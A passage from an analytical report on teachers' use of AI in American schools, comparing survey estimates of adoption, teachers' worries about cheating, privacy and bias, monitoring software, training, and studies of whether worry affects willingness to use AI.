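Vendors and school rules rely heavily on human review, which catches some errors. When Common Sense Media asked MagicSchool for a picture of a "thug", the tool produced religious images of Jesus, an error any teacher would notice. But a reviewer would have no reason to question a slightly sterner behaviour plan or a 68 in place of a 70. Prothero also describes automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated suggestions too much, and reports Torney's concern that new teachers lack the experience to spot errors.

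Nobody appears to have measured how often teachers correct a biased mark or plan. Sacurom's practice shows that some teachers are careful, but she builds her own tools and is hardly typical. Until someone measures this, schools should not count human review as a safeguard against bias, though it is still a sensible safeguard against factual mistakes.

Review would work better if the teacher marked some essays before seeing the software's scores. Comparing the marks on 20 essays could show that the software is too harsh or gives too many essays middling scores. It could not show a gap between groups, because the sample might include only three or four English learners. A district could look for such a gap by pooling several thousand of these marks.

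Routine fairness tests are the most promising remedy because they can find patterns that no individual teacher can see. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend asking for the decision in several formats and planting an artificial bias to confirm that the test can detect one. In their study, being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference did, so a test must also vary the order. A result applies only to the use tested. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* offers a framework that can check a particular application but cannot rank models in general. Because the models differed so much in the counselling study, a vendor that switches models would need to test again.

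Testing a tool for bias is useful only if someone acts on a bad result. Badola, Zhang and Li found in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* that companies training their own essay scorers can reduce bias by adding AI-generated essays for under-represented groups to the training data. A school that buys a finished product cannot change the training data, so it would have to press the vendor to act. That is easier if the contract requires fairness testing, as the teachers' union standard does. The contract should also require the vendor to publish its prompts and outputs, so that another dispute like the one between Common Sense Media and the two companies does not end with each side reporting a different result.

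## What teachers say in surveys

Survey estimates of how many American teachers use AI vary widely. For the 2024–25 school year, the Center for Democracy & Technology found that 85% of teachers used it, while RAND found that 53% did.

### How many teachers use AI

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports the Center's survey of 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12, conducted online between June and August 2025. The Center listed ways to use AI and counted teachers as users if at least one had featured in their classes during the past school year. The list included developing curriculum and content (69% of teachers), grading (45%) and adaptive tests, which get harder or easier as a student answers (41%). It also included remote proctoring, in which software watches students take a test at home. Schools were using adaptive tests and remote proctoring well before ChatGPT. Some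 teachers did not choose the AI, with 24% saying that it had appeared automatically in a tool they already used.

RAND asks a narrower question of a standing panel that represents public school teachers nationwide. In 2023–24, teachers of English, mathematics and science chose one of four statements, according to *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues. RAND counted as users only those who chose "I've used AI tools or products for instructional planning or teaching", a quarter of the teachers. In spring 2025 the share was 53%, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). This appears to be RAND's most recent figure for teachers.

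Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation surveyed 2,232 teachers in April 2025 (The 74, *Survey*). Six in ten had used AI tools for their work that school year (Fortune, 2025). Gallup's newest figure is 59% (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Education Week's research centre got almost the same result, with 61% of teachers in 2025 using AI tools "a little", "some" or "a lot" (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms*).

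Two other surveys covered different people or a different period. IBM, which sells AI, commissioned Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), which surveyed 1,019 educators in July 2026, only 626 of them classroom teachers. The University of Illinois' *How are Illinois Teachers Using AI?* describes a state survey of nearly 900 teachers. Its results are unweighted, meaning they were not adjusted to match the state's teachers as a whole.

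| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Democracy & Technology | June–August 2025 | Teachers, grades 6–12 | Any listed use in class in 2024–25 | 85% |
| RAND | Spring 2025 | Teachers of English, mathematics and science | Planning or teaching | 53% |
| Gallup | April 2025 | Public school teachers, all grades | Use for work in 2024–25 | 60% |
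| Gallup | Published October 2026 | K-12 educators | Use in the past year | 59% |
| Education Week | 2025 | Teachers | At least "a little" use | 61% |
| Morning Consult | July 2026 | Teachers, school leaders and other staff | Any experience with AI tools | 84% |
| University of Illinois | 2025 | Illinois teachers who chose to reply | Use in the past 12 months | 68% |

Most of the 32-point gap between the Center and RAND comes from what they counted and whom they asked. The item on the Center's list closest to RAND's question is curriculum and content development, at 69%. The Center also left out elementary teachers, who use AI less. In RAND's 2023–24 survey, 34% of secondary teachers used it, compared with 18% of elementary teachers and 25% overall. If secondary teachers were still nine points above the average in 2025, RAND's figure for them would be about 62%, seven points below the Center's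 69%. Differences in subject, timing and recruitment could easily explain the rest. For example, the Center filled quotas online, and people who answer online polls may be more comfortable with new software.

It is hard to tell from these percentages how heavily teachers rely on AI. In the Center's survey, 15% of teachers reported no uses, about 17% reported only one or two, and 29% reported seven or more. Gallup found that about three in ten used AI at least once a week. For privacy and bias, the kind of use matters more than the number or frequency of uses. For example, the 45% of teachers whose classes used AI for grading probably had to supply students' work.

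Teachers' use of AI grew quickly and then leveled off. Education Week put the share of teachers using it at 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, and RAND's figure more than doubled in a year. Gallup's figure then barely moved between 2025 and 2026. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) also reports that educators' use held steady over the past year. Some of the remaining teachers may never start. In Education Week's 2025 data, 21% had never used AI in class and did not plan to.

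All of these surveys are American, so the shares could be very different in countries where schools buy less software or governments set stricter rules.

### What worries teachers most

The Center's survey allows the best ranking of worries, because the same 806 teachers answered all the questions.

| Worry | Share of teachers |
|---|---|
| AI will weaken skills such as writing and critical thinking | 71% |
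| Students will accept what a chatbot tells them without questioning it | 71% |
| Being able to tell whether a student's work is their own | 66% |
| AI tools will give teachers wrong or incomplete information | 59% |
| Companies will have access to the data that classroom AI collects on students | 54% |
| The privacy and security of student data that the school collects and stores | 35% |

Thinking skills and cheating were also the top concerns in other polls. *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (Gaines, June 2026) reports on an NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 teachers, most of whom worried that AI was making it harder for students to think for themselves. Educators in the Morning Consult survey were most concerned that students would depend on AI or use it to cheat.

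Privacy ranks lower among teachers' concerns, but how much lower depends on the question. More than half of teachers worried about companies having access to data from classroom AI, while 35% worried about data that the school collects and stores. Teachers may trust their own school more than its suppliers. In practice the two concerns are hard to separate, because a vendor usually holds the school's records, as PowerSchool did. Quoting either figure alone would therefore be misleading.

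The Center published no figure for how many teachers worry about bias, but 10% told it that an AI system had treated students unfairly at their school in the past year. This is a poor measure of how often such treatment happens, because teachers can rarely spot the kind of bias that the audits found. Those teachers probably saw something more obvious or heard a complaint.

Visibility may also explain the ranking as a whole. A teacher may see a suspicious essay every week and watch a student give up on a hard paragraph. News of a data breach arrives in a letter from the district, usually months later, and a biased grade looks like any other grade. The low ranking of privacy and bias is therefore weak evidence that these problems are smaller than cheating. It is better evidence of what teachers want help with. Asked what training on AI should include, teachers chose effective use, how to detect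 AI-written work and how to respond to it as their top three topics. (Parents put privacy first.)

Some teachers use AI even with the most sensitive records. Of 275 licensed special education teachers in the Center's survey, 57% had used AI to help with disability support plans, which Common Sense Media advises against. The figure was 39% the previous year, but the Center had changed the question.

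Educators are almost evenly split on AI in general. In a summer 2025 survey that Education Week reported, 47% of educators expected AI to harm teaching and learning over the next five years and 43% expected it to help. Gallup found that 28% of teachers opposed AI tools in the classroom.

### How common monitoring software is

In the Center's survey, 89% of teachers said their school monitored students' online activity. The share has been 88% or 89% in each of the past four school years, so monitoring was already routine before most teachers used AI.

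However, the Center defines monitoring broadly, as any technology that tracks what students do online, including when they log in, what they search for and what is on their screens. It can be part of the system where students collect their assignments. A school that only records logins could count, and so could one where teachers watch students' screens live during a lesson. The 89% therefore does not mean that nine in ten schools have something like Gaggle.

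Of the 716 teachers who reported monitoring, nine in ten said it covered school-issued devices, and 29% said it covered students' personal devices. Half said their school monitored only during school hours on school days, and 39% said it continued outside those times. These answers seem to conflict with the finding by O'Daffer and colleagues that 12 of 14 monitoring companies track students around the clock. Schools may switch off some features, many may use simpler products, and some teachers may not know what the software does.

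Teachers report other forms of school surveillance too. In 2024–25, 61% said their school used student data to predict things such as who might drop out or who was ready for college. 34% said their school tracked students' location through phones, laptops or digital hall passes, and 33% said it used cameras with facial recognition. One in five said their school or district tried to predict which students would commit a crime or an act of violence. These figures depend on what teachers have heard, and few teachers see what administrators buy.

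The Center asked students and parents whether they were comfortable with monitoring but published no equivalent figure for teachers, so it is harder to say how many teachers object. It also did not report how many teachers fear that software is watching them as well as their students. Evidence on that fear has to come from other sources, such as union negotiations.

### Training and guidance

Education Week found that 50% of American teachers had attended at least one training session on AI by autumn 2025, up from 29% in early 2024. In the Center's survey, 48% had received training on their school's policies for teachers' use of AI, and 86% of those found it helpful.

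This training more often covered how to use the tools than what could go wrong. Of all the teachers, 29% said it had included advice on using AI effectively, 22% said it had covered general risks such as bias and inaccuracy, and only 14% had learned what to do when a tool seems to give wrong or biased results. About seven in ten had received training on student data privacy in general. That probably helps with rules about sharing records, but it may not cover chatbots.

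One training session may not be enough. *Survey* (Rubin, 2026) reports on a poll by Educators for Excellence, a teachers' advocacy group, in which only 37% of teachers said they had received adequate training for their own use of AI, and 43% said they had received none on helping students use it. Morning Consult nonetheless found that 83% of educators were confident they were prepared to teach AI literacy, meaning how to understand and use AI. Both can be true because a teacher can explain what a chatbot is without knowing whether it is legal to paste an essay into one. New teachers may arrive better prepared, as *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (Klein, 2026) reports that most teacher education programmes now offer at least some instruction on AI.

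Formal guidance on AI is much rarer than training. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Malek Ash and Senseman, reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026. Only 18% had received formal guidance from administrators, such as a written policy. Another 48% had received only informal guidance, such as a conversation, and 34% had received none. Gallup drew the sample from RAND's teacher panel, and the margin of error is 2.5 points (Walton Family Foundation and Gallup, *Unclear and Unrealistic Expectations Threaten Teacher Retention and Wellbeing*, 2026).

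The lack of guidance matters most for grading, where 58% of teachers had none, so a teacher deciding whether to upload a class's essays usually has to judge the privacy risks alone. Even when guidance exists, it often leaves the decision to the teacher. Among teachers who had some guidance on grading, 36% said it encouraged them to use AI, 10% said it discouraged them, and 54% said it did neither.

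Polls get worse results when they ask whether AI rules are clear than when they ask whether guidance exists. In the NPR/Ipsos poll, 52% of teachers said their school had not offered clear guidance on AI (Lombardo, 2026). Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear, according to the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on AI, which also found that half of schools had no policy (Constantin, 2026).

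Poorer districts are less likely to offer teachers AI training. Education Week (2025) reported RAND's finding that 67% of low-poverty districts had introduced such training, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. Based on the districts' own plans, RAND projected that nearly all low-poverty districts but only six in ten high-poverty ones would have done so by autumn 2025, which would widen the gap from 28 points to almost 40. A projection is weaker evidence than a count, and a district that has introduced training has not necessarily reached every teacher.

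Poorer schools were also less likely to have guidance on AI. Kaufman and colleagues found that 25% of principals in the lowest-poverty schools reported guidance in 2023–24, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools. Two years later, Gallup still found that teachers in wealthier schools were somewhat more likely to receive guidance, although most of it was informal. Teachers in the poorest schools were also less likely to use AI in 2023–24, which may have limited the harm from missing guidance at first. If their use has since caught up, more of them are now using AI without rules.

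### Do schools that use more AI have more data breaches?

Nearly a quarter of teachers (23%) told the Center that their school had a large-scale breach of student data in 2024–25. The share rose with the number of ways a teacher used AI: 18% of those with up to two uses, 23% of those with three to six, and 28% of those with seven or more. The report describes schools' embrace of AI as "connected to" increased risks in its subtitle and as correlated with them in its text, but the correlation does not show that AI use causes breaches.

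The ten-point gap between the lightest and heaviest users is probably not due to chance, because its margin of error is about seven or eight points with 259 teachers in one group and 226 in the other. But each five-point step could be due to chance.

The main problem is that the Center measured AI use by teacher but breaches by school. A teacher who plans every lesson with a chatbot and a colleague who avoids AI fall into different groups, but their school has one breach record. One teacher's lesson planning cannot have caused a breach of the district's database. AI could explain the pattern only if heavy users worked in schools that had adopted AI widely and thieves got in through those schools' AI tools.

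A simpler explanation is that some schools have more technology of every kind. As an invented example, suppose that schools with many digital systems have a 30% chance of a breach in a given year, schools with few have a 15% chance, and AI affects neither figure. Teachers who use AI heavily mostly work in the schools with many systems, and light users mostly work in the schools with few.

| Type of school | Chance of a breach | Where light AI users work | Where heavy AI users work |
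|---|---|---|---|
| Many digital systems | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Few digital systems | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| **Breaches that teachers report** | | **18%** | **27%** |

The result is almost exactly the Center's pattern, although AI caused none of these breaches.

The PowerSchool theft, which did not involve AI, could have contributed in this way. The company told schools about it in January 2025, in the middle of the school year the Center asked about. Teachers at any affected school could truthfully report a large breach, whether or not they used AI.

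Heavy users may also know more about breaches because they follow technology news and read the district's notices, or they may be more inclined to tick boxes on any list. The answers about deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) fit these explanations. Of the teachers with few or no uses of AI, 13% had heard of a deepfake of someone connected to their school, compared with 45% of those with many uses. Writing worksheets with AI is very unlikely to have caused this difference, though schools where everyone uses AI might have more breaches and more deepfakes.

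AI could still add some risk, since every tool with access to student records gives intruders another way in. To find out whether this has led to breaches, researchers would need incident records that show when each breach happened and how the intruder got in. They could then count how many involved an AI tool, and compare the same districts before and after they bought one.

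## Whether worry changes what teachers do

Teachers who use AI least worry most about some of its effects, but they worry less than other teachers about student privacy. Laird and colleagues report that in the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey, 78% of the lightest users worried about being able to tell whether a student's work was their own, compared with 48% of the heaviest users. In the same survey, 28% of the lightest users worried about the student data that schools hold, compared with nearly 40% of the other teachers.

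Studies of teachers' willingness to adopt AI have similar findings. Teachers who find AI useful say they will use it. Teachers with more concerns tend to trust it less, but several studies find that worry about risk or ethics makes little difference to their willingness to use it. This evidence is limited because nearly all of it comes from single questionnaires, and few researchers have checked what the teachers did afterwards.

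### The technology acceptance model

Fred Davis, an information systems researcher, published the technology acceptance model in 1989 to explain why people use some software and ignore the rest. In the model, perceived usefulness is the belief that a tool would improve one's work, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take little effort. These two beliefs shape a person's attitude to the tool, the attitude shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to use. Perceived ease of use also affects perceived usefulness, because a tool that takes a long time to learn seems less useful to a busy teacher.

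In *Breaking Barriers*, a review for the online education provider Michigan Virtual, McGehee (2024) treats intending to use a tool as essentially the same as adopting it. In a school the two can differ, because the district often decides which tools teachers use.

The original model deals with what a tool does for the person using it and leaves out privacy. When a teacher uploads a student's essay, the teacher saves time, but the student bears most of the risk if the essay leaks. Researchers who study AI have therefore added trust, perceived risk and ethical concern to the model. Trust here means being willing to become vulnerable by relying on the tool, for instance by letting it write feedback that the teacher may have to defend to a parent. Perceived risk covers harms such as a data leak, and ethical concern usually adds bias, cheating and unclear responsibility for mistakes.

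It is less clear where worry belongs in the model. It could lower willingness directly, or it could lower trust, which then lowers willingness. It could also weaken the effect of usefulness, so that a worried teacher agrees that a grading tool would save three hours a week and still declines it. A study that tests only for a direct effect could miss either of the last two. Mosia, Nannim and colleagues (2026) tested both on 130 South African student teachers in *Preservice mathematics teachers' AI adoption intentions*.

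### How a path coefficient works

Researchers usually test these models with structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates all the proposed effects at once. Each effect gets a path coefficient, which is the expected change in one attitude when another rises by one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) and the other influences on the first stay the same.

For *What Explains Teachers' Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?* (2024), Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues surveyed 508 school teachers in Brazil, Israel, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the United States between November 2022 and June 2023. Teachers' trust in classroom AI correlated at 0.62 with the benefits they expected and at −0.50 with their concerns. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, −1 that one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 that they are unrelated.)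 Expected benefits and concerns also correlated with each other, at −0.33, so a worried teacher may distrust AI partly because they also expect less from it.

To separate the two influences, call the direct effect of benefits on trust *b* and the direct effect of concerns *c*. Each correlation with trust is the sum of a direct effect and a part that runs through the other attitude:

$$0.62 = b - 0.33c$$

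$$-0.50 = c - 0.33b$$

Solving gives about 0.51 for *b* (benefits) and −0.33 for *c* (concerns). Among teachers who expect the same benefits, those whose concerns are one standard deviation higher have trust about a third of a standard deviation lower. Concerns therefore matter about two-thirds as much as benefits, and a third less than the raw correlation suggests. Viberg and colleagues published 0.45 and −0.36 from an ordinary regression. Their figures differ because they are in points on a five-point scale instead of standard deviations.

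A structural equation model does the same thing with more attitudes, and treats each attitude as a hidden quantity behind several survey questions. The software estimates the coefficients that best reproduce the pattern of answers. It cannot show which way the effects run, because the researcher decides that beforehand. The three correlations above would fit equally well if teachers who distrust AI went looking for reasons to worry about it.

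### Trust in six countries

The six-country survey is good evidence that worry and trust are connected. Benefits and concerns together explained 49% of the variation in trust. Norwegian and American teachers averaged 3.7 out of 5 for concern and about 3 for trust, while Brazilian teachers averaged 2.9 for concern and 3.7 for trust. Age, gender and level of education made no detectable difference.

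This is much weaker evidence about privacy. The concerns scale averages nine statements, and the example Viberg and colleagues give is that algorithms do not understand the social, emotional and motivational side of teaching. A teacher who agrees with that statement doubts whether the software is any good, and would naturally trust it less.

The trust scale may also measure some of the willingness it is used to predict. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of AI lesson planning in low-resource schools, used a nine-statement trust questionnaire that is probably a version of the same scale. One of its statements is "I will use AI-based technology in my class when available." A trust score that includes this statement would predict willingness partly because it already measures it.

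The researchers used convenience samples, meaning teachers they could easily reach. All 68 Americans worked in one school district in upstate New York, and the 41 Brazilians came through social media, mailing lists and professional networks. The differences between countries may come from the networks used to recruit teachers.

### Studies in which worry made no difference

For *K-12 Teachers’ Adoption of Generative AI for Teaching* (2026), researchers at Southwest University in Chongqing surveyed 218 Chinese school teachers about their willingness to use generative AI. They included ethical worry and usefulness in the same model. Their ethical risk scale covered worries such as bias, misuse of student data and cheating. They measured anxiety, meaning unease about using the tools, separately.

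| Effect | Path coefficient |
|---|---|
| Usefulness on willingness | 0.357 |
| Ease of use on willingness | 0.357 |
| Ethical worry on willingness, directly | 0.069 (not significant) |
| Ethical worry on anxiety | 0.486 |
| Anxiety on willingness | −0.048 (not significant) |

The model predicts that if a teacher of average willingness came to see AI as one standard deviation more useful, their willingness would rise by 0.357 standard deviations, enough to pass about 14 of every 100 colleagues. If the same teacher instead became one standard deviation more worried about ethics, their willingness would rise by 0.046 standard deviations, enough to pass about two. This total combines a direct effect of 0.069 with an indirect effect of −0.023 through anxiety. The worry raises anxiety by 0.486 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of anxiety lowers willingness by 0.048 (0.486 × −0.048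 = −0.023).

The reported p-value of 0.299 implies a margin of error from roughly −0.06 to 0.20 for the direct effect of ethical worry, which is too uncertain to show that worry makes teachers keener to use AI. Even at −0.06, worry would put teachers off about a sixth as much as usefulness attracts them.

The effect of worry could be larger than the study found, for two reasons. Some 83% of the teachers had already used generative AI and all had volunteered, so teachers whom worry had kept from using it were mostly missing from the sample. The model also has no path from ethical worry to usefulness, so if a teacher thinks a tool less useful because its marks might be biased, the whole effect is counted under usefulness.

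Several other studies found nothing either:

- Liu, Wang and Lei (2025), in *Adopting Generative AI in Future Classrooms*, had student teachers at one American university try Khanmigo and then complete a questionnaire. Usefulness, ease and confidence predicted willingness to use such tools, and perceived cyber risk did not.
- Sibug, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Among Teachers*, surveyed 260 teachers in the Philippines. Concerns had no significant effect on confidence (−0.104) or on attitudes to AI (0.220).
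- *Utility judgments, risk concerns, and generative AI use intention* covered first-year university students. The link between risk and intention changed with the way the researchers analysed the same answers, and earlier studies had found effects in both directions.

The Philippine result deserves little weight. The published average for attitudes is 4.92 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.86. Those figures cannot both be right, because the largest standard deviation possible with that average is 0.56. Average concern was also low, at 2.14, so there was little worry that could have had an effect.

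These results may arise partly because teachers can be both worried and enthusiastic about AI. The Chinese teachers rated AI's usefulness at 3.96 out of 5 and its ethical risks at 3.26, both above the midpoint. *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026) reports the same mixture on a much larger scale. A teacher can think that a chatbot writes good quizzes and that its maker keeps too much data, but only the first belief is relevant to whether to ask it for a quiz.

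Literature reviews do not establish the size of the effect. *Understanding factors influencing AI adoption in education* pooled 17 studies statistically, but its model contained only ease, usefulness, attitude and intention, not worry. McGehee covered more than 60 studies, 16 of them about AI, and rated anxiety as strongly reducing how useful and easy technology seems. However, McGehee used ChatGPT to turn the individual findings into those overall ratings, with other chatbots as a check. The review is therefore a guide to what researchers have studied, but it cannot supply an average coefficient for worry.

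### One questionnaire, answered once

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, notes that most papers on education rely on surveys of teachers and students. When people rate their worry and their willingness on the same form, their habits of answering can create or hide a link between the two. For example, if general enthusiasm for AI accounts for a quarter of the variation in each of two answers, the answers will have a correlation of 0.25 even if nothing else connects them.

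Teachers who are enthusiastic about AI give low scores for worry and high scores for willingness, which makes worry look like a stronger deterrent than it is. A habit of agreeing with every statement has the opposite effect, because it raises both scores and can hide a real deterrent. The Chinese researchers tried to limit such habits by keeping the survey anonymous and reverse-scoring some statements, but they acknowledge that these steps do not remove the problem.

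Collecting all the answers on one questionnaire can also make a model look better than it is. The model in *Preschool Teachers' Intentions to Use GenAI* explained 71% of the variation in teachers' stated intentions, but the researchers say this figure may be inflated for that reason. Models that use questionnaire answers to predict what teachers actually do explain much less of the variation.

### What teachers did

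Cukurova, Miao and Brooker (2023), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Schools*, surveyed 792 public school teachers in the United Arab Emirates about an adaptive learning platform, software that chooses exercises according to how each student is doing. They compared the teachers' answers with the number of days each teacher was active on the platform during the first half of the 2022–23 school year.

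Teachers who had found their professional development helpful were active on more days. This was the strongest link, with a correlation of 0.25. The correlations were 0.23 for belief that the platform would succeed, 0.18 for trust in it and 0.14 for ease of use. These links are weak, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation. All the answers together explained 24%.

The survey asked about privacy worry, but it was not among the 18 answers significantly linked to use. The teachers leaned towards having such concerns, scoring 2.25 out of 5 on a statement that they had none. The weakest of the 18 links was 0.11, so any effect of privacy worry was probably smaller than that. Cukurova and colleagues still list minimal ethical problems among the essential conditions for adoption, but their usage records do not support that part of the conclusion.

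This might look like the privacy paradox, which *Understanding ChatGPT adoption among medical students* defines as a gap between people's stated privacy concerns and their later behaviour. But the platform was the main learning resource for six core subjects in every public school from grade 5 to grade 12. A teacher who objected to its handling of data had no easy way to stop using it, so worry had little chance to show up in the records. Cukurova and colleagues criticise acceptance models for just this reason, since the models concentrate on individual teachers when a ministry or a principal often makes the decision. (Two of the three researchers work for ALEF Education, an education company in the Emirates. The paper does not name the platform.)

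The Emirati study is therefore good evidence about how much teachers use software their schools have already adopted, but it cannot show what worried teachers would do if they were free to refuse it.

### Why light users worry more

American teachers have more choice. The table compares the Center for Democracy & Technology's light, moderate and heavy users of AI, the same three groups as in its figures on data breaches.

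| | Few or no uses | Some uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about telling whether work is the student's own | 78% | 69% | 48% |
| Student AI use has added to teachers' burden of checking whose work it is | 78% | 73% | 62% |
| AI is more a distraction from learning than a help | 50% | 34% | 33% |
| Using AI takes more time than it is worth | 38% | 24% | 24% |
| AI gives teachers more time with students | 33% | 59% | 74% |
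| An AI system failed, treated students unfairly or damaged trust in the school | 10% | 22% | 38% |

Laird and colleagues summarise the first part of this pattern as lower use going with higher concern. Worry could plausibly deter use in the case of beliefs about distraction and wasted time, but those are judgements that AI is not useful, and the acceptance model already predicts that people avoid tools they find useless. This explanation fits privacy concerns badly, because the teachers who worried more about student data used AI in more ways.

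Another possibility is that using AI reduces worry. A teacher who works with chatbots every week may learn what their writing sounds like, or start setting essays that students plan in class, and so feel less helpless about cheating. But using AI also seems to increase some worries. Heavy users were nearly four times as likely as light users to report that an AI system had failed or caused harm at their school, and a teacher who uploads students' work has more reason to wonder where it goes.

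Something else could also explain both the worry and the low use, and the best candidate is confidence. In the six-country survey, teachers who felt more capable with classroom AI expected more benefits and had fewer concerns. A one-point rise in confidence went with a 0.16-point rise in trust, but only a 0.05-point rise (not statistically significant) after accounting for expected benefits and concerns. This is consistent with confidence changing how teachers see the tools, which then changes how much they trust them.

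The subject a teacher teaches may also matter. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) reports on a RAND survey of 1,020 teachers in autumn 2023, when 18% used AI for teaching. Teachers of English and social studies were more likely to use it. These teachers mark a lot of essays and presumably see more suspicious ones than other teachers do. If worry about cheating kept teachers away from AI, one would expect English teachers to use it less than others.

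All three explanations probably hold for some teachers, but a survey that questions each teacher once cannot show how many each one fits. Researchers would have to ask the same teachers about their worries in September, record their AI use through the year, and ask again in June. If worry deters use, teachers who were more worried in September should use AI less over the following months than equally confident colleagues who were less worried. If using AI reduces worry, teachers who used it more in the autumn should be less worried in June than they were in September.

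### Which tasks teachers accept

A worried teacher may not give up AI altogether. They would more likely use it for a quiz on photosynthesis but keep it away from a student's personal essay. A question about general willingness to use AI would not capture this difference.

*Teaching With AI* (2026), a small American Institutes for Research study of one large urban district, seems to show that worry affects which tasks educators use AI for. In the study, 94% of educators used AI in some capacity and 56% used it regularly. They used it more for lesson planning, adapting material to students' levels, writing to parents and administrative tasks than for grading, giving feedback and analysing student work, which require a student's writing. Privacy was among the concerns they raised.

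The 94% comes from a survey with 19 respondents. Both percentages match 18 answers (17 of 18 and 10 of 18), so one person probably skipped the question. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the true share of users could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%, and the share of regular users from about 34% to 75%. The institute also held two focus groups and two interviews with district leaders, which help explain what teachers do but don't make the percentages more precise.

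Larger surveys show a similar gap between planning and grading. Teachers in the Center's survey reported using AI far more often to develop curriculum and content than to grade. Diliberti and colleagues found that the most common uses in 2023 were adapting content to students' levels and generating materials. These results support the pattern, but they do not show that privacy concerns cause it.

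Some of the evidence fits poorly with the idea that privacy worries keep teachers from using AI on tasks involving sensitive information. More than half of the special education teachers in the Center's survey used it for disability support plans. A larger share of teachers in that survey used AI to grade than to reduce administrative work. Many teachers also run students' essays through AI-writing detectors. Even in the district study, writing to parents was among the more common uses, and a message about a child's behaviour can be as private as an essay.

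Teachers have simpler reasons to plan with AI but grade without it. A weak worksheet wastes a few minutes of a teacher's time, whereas a wrong mark can hurt a student and bring a complaint from a parent. Some districts, including New York City, forbid AI grading. A teacher can check a lesson plan by reading it once, but checking a mark means reading the essay, which uses up most of the time the software was meant to save. Many teachers also prefer to mark work themselves because it shows them what a class has misunderstood.

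A district could test the privacy explanation by offering two versions of the same grading tool, a standard one and one that removes students' names and keeps nothing after returning the comments. If privacy worries hold teachers back, more of them should grade with the second version. If they use both equally little, something else is holding them back. A similar test for bias could show half of the teachers the results of an independent fairness audit before they decide whether to use the tool. None of the studies above ran an experiment of this kind, so the idea that worry steers teachers towards some uses is plausible but untested.

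### Does training or a clear rule help?

Training has reduced teachers' worries in at least one set of experiments. In *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program*, Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022) worked with school science teachers and AI-Grader, a tool that assesses students' answers. They explained how the software reaches decisions compared with human experts, and how it could add to a teacher's strengths instead of replacing the teacher. These explanations reduced concerns and raised trust. According to Viberg and colleagues, the teachers were more willing to use such tools by the end of the programme and suggested new ways to fit them into lessons.

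The kind of explanation seems to matter. *The impact of explainable AI on teachers' trust and acceptance* found that teachers understood explanations based on subject knowledge better than those based on patterns in the data, and that understanding, trust and acceptance were correlated. Teachers also cared whether the tool would cut their workload. Nazaretsky and colleagues advise that teachers should be able to review, change or override the software's recommendations before students see them.

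Training can make teachers more confident about using AI without playing down its risks. *A Guiding Framework for K-12 Teachers in Creating AI-powered Learning Technologies* (2026) describes a workshop in which teachers built their own classroom tools by telling AI what they wanted. Beforehand, the participants rarely considered that AI might reflect social biases. Afterwards, they spoke about bias more critically and felt readier to use AI in lessons. These findings rest on what the teachers said, and people tend to be generous about a workshop they have just finished. Still, the findings count against the fear that teaching staff about bias will discourage them from using AI.

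It is harder to show that training increases use. The best evidence is the correlation of 0.25 in the Emirati usage records between use and how helpful teachers had found their training. It does not compare teachers who had training with those who had none, and teachers who use a platform a lot may get more out of a course about it. In the Philippine survey, institutional support strongly predicted confidence (0.537), and confidence predicted favourable attitudes, but the survey did not measure use and its figures are unreliable.

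In the United States, AI training for teachers and their use of AI have grown together. Diliberti and colleagues found that 60% of districts planned to have trained teachers on AI by the end of the 2023–24 school year, and Education Week's surveys since then show sharp rises in the shares of teachers who have had training and who use AI. Over the same period, the tools improved a lot and vendors built them into software that schools already had, so use might have risen without any training. The training was also meant to get teachers to use AI. District leaders told the RAND researchers that they were focusing more on this than on writing rules for students.

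There is even less evidence on whether clear rules affect teachers' use of AI. No study described here compared teachers' use before and after a school adopted a policy. In RAND's 2023–24 surveys, schools in poorer areas had less guidance and teachers there used AI less, but those schools also differ in money, staffing and equipment. The effect would presumably depend on the rule. A list of approved tools might reassure a teacher who is afraid of breaking privacy law, while a ban on AI grading would reduce the practice or lead teachers to hide it. A district could test the effect of its rules by introducing them in half of its schools in September and the rest in January, then comparing the two groups' usage records for the autumn.

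More use and less worry are not always the right goals. Some worries rest on misunderstandings that an explanation can correct, such as the idea that a grading tool exists to replace the teacher. Other worries are accurate. Schools in Alberta and Newfoundland had good reason to worry about how long PowerSchool kept their old records, and training teachers would not have gotten those records deleted.

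## Parents' views and the lawsuit against Google

Parents usually have even less say over classroom AI than teachers do. The National Parents Union (2026), an advocacy group, polled 1,511 parents of American public school students in February. 30% said their child's school had asked parents for their views on AI that school year, and 37% said it had told them about its AI policies. But 79% wanted to take part in decisions about AI, while 16% preferred to leave them to the school. On December 1, 2026, parents from eight states sued Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas, for putting its AI model, Gemini, into software that schools already used.

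### What parents told pollsters

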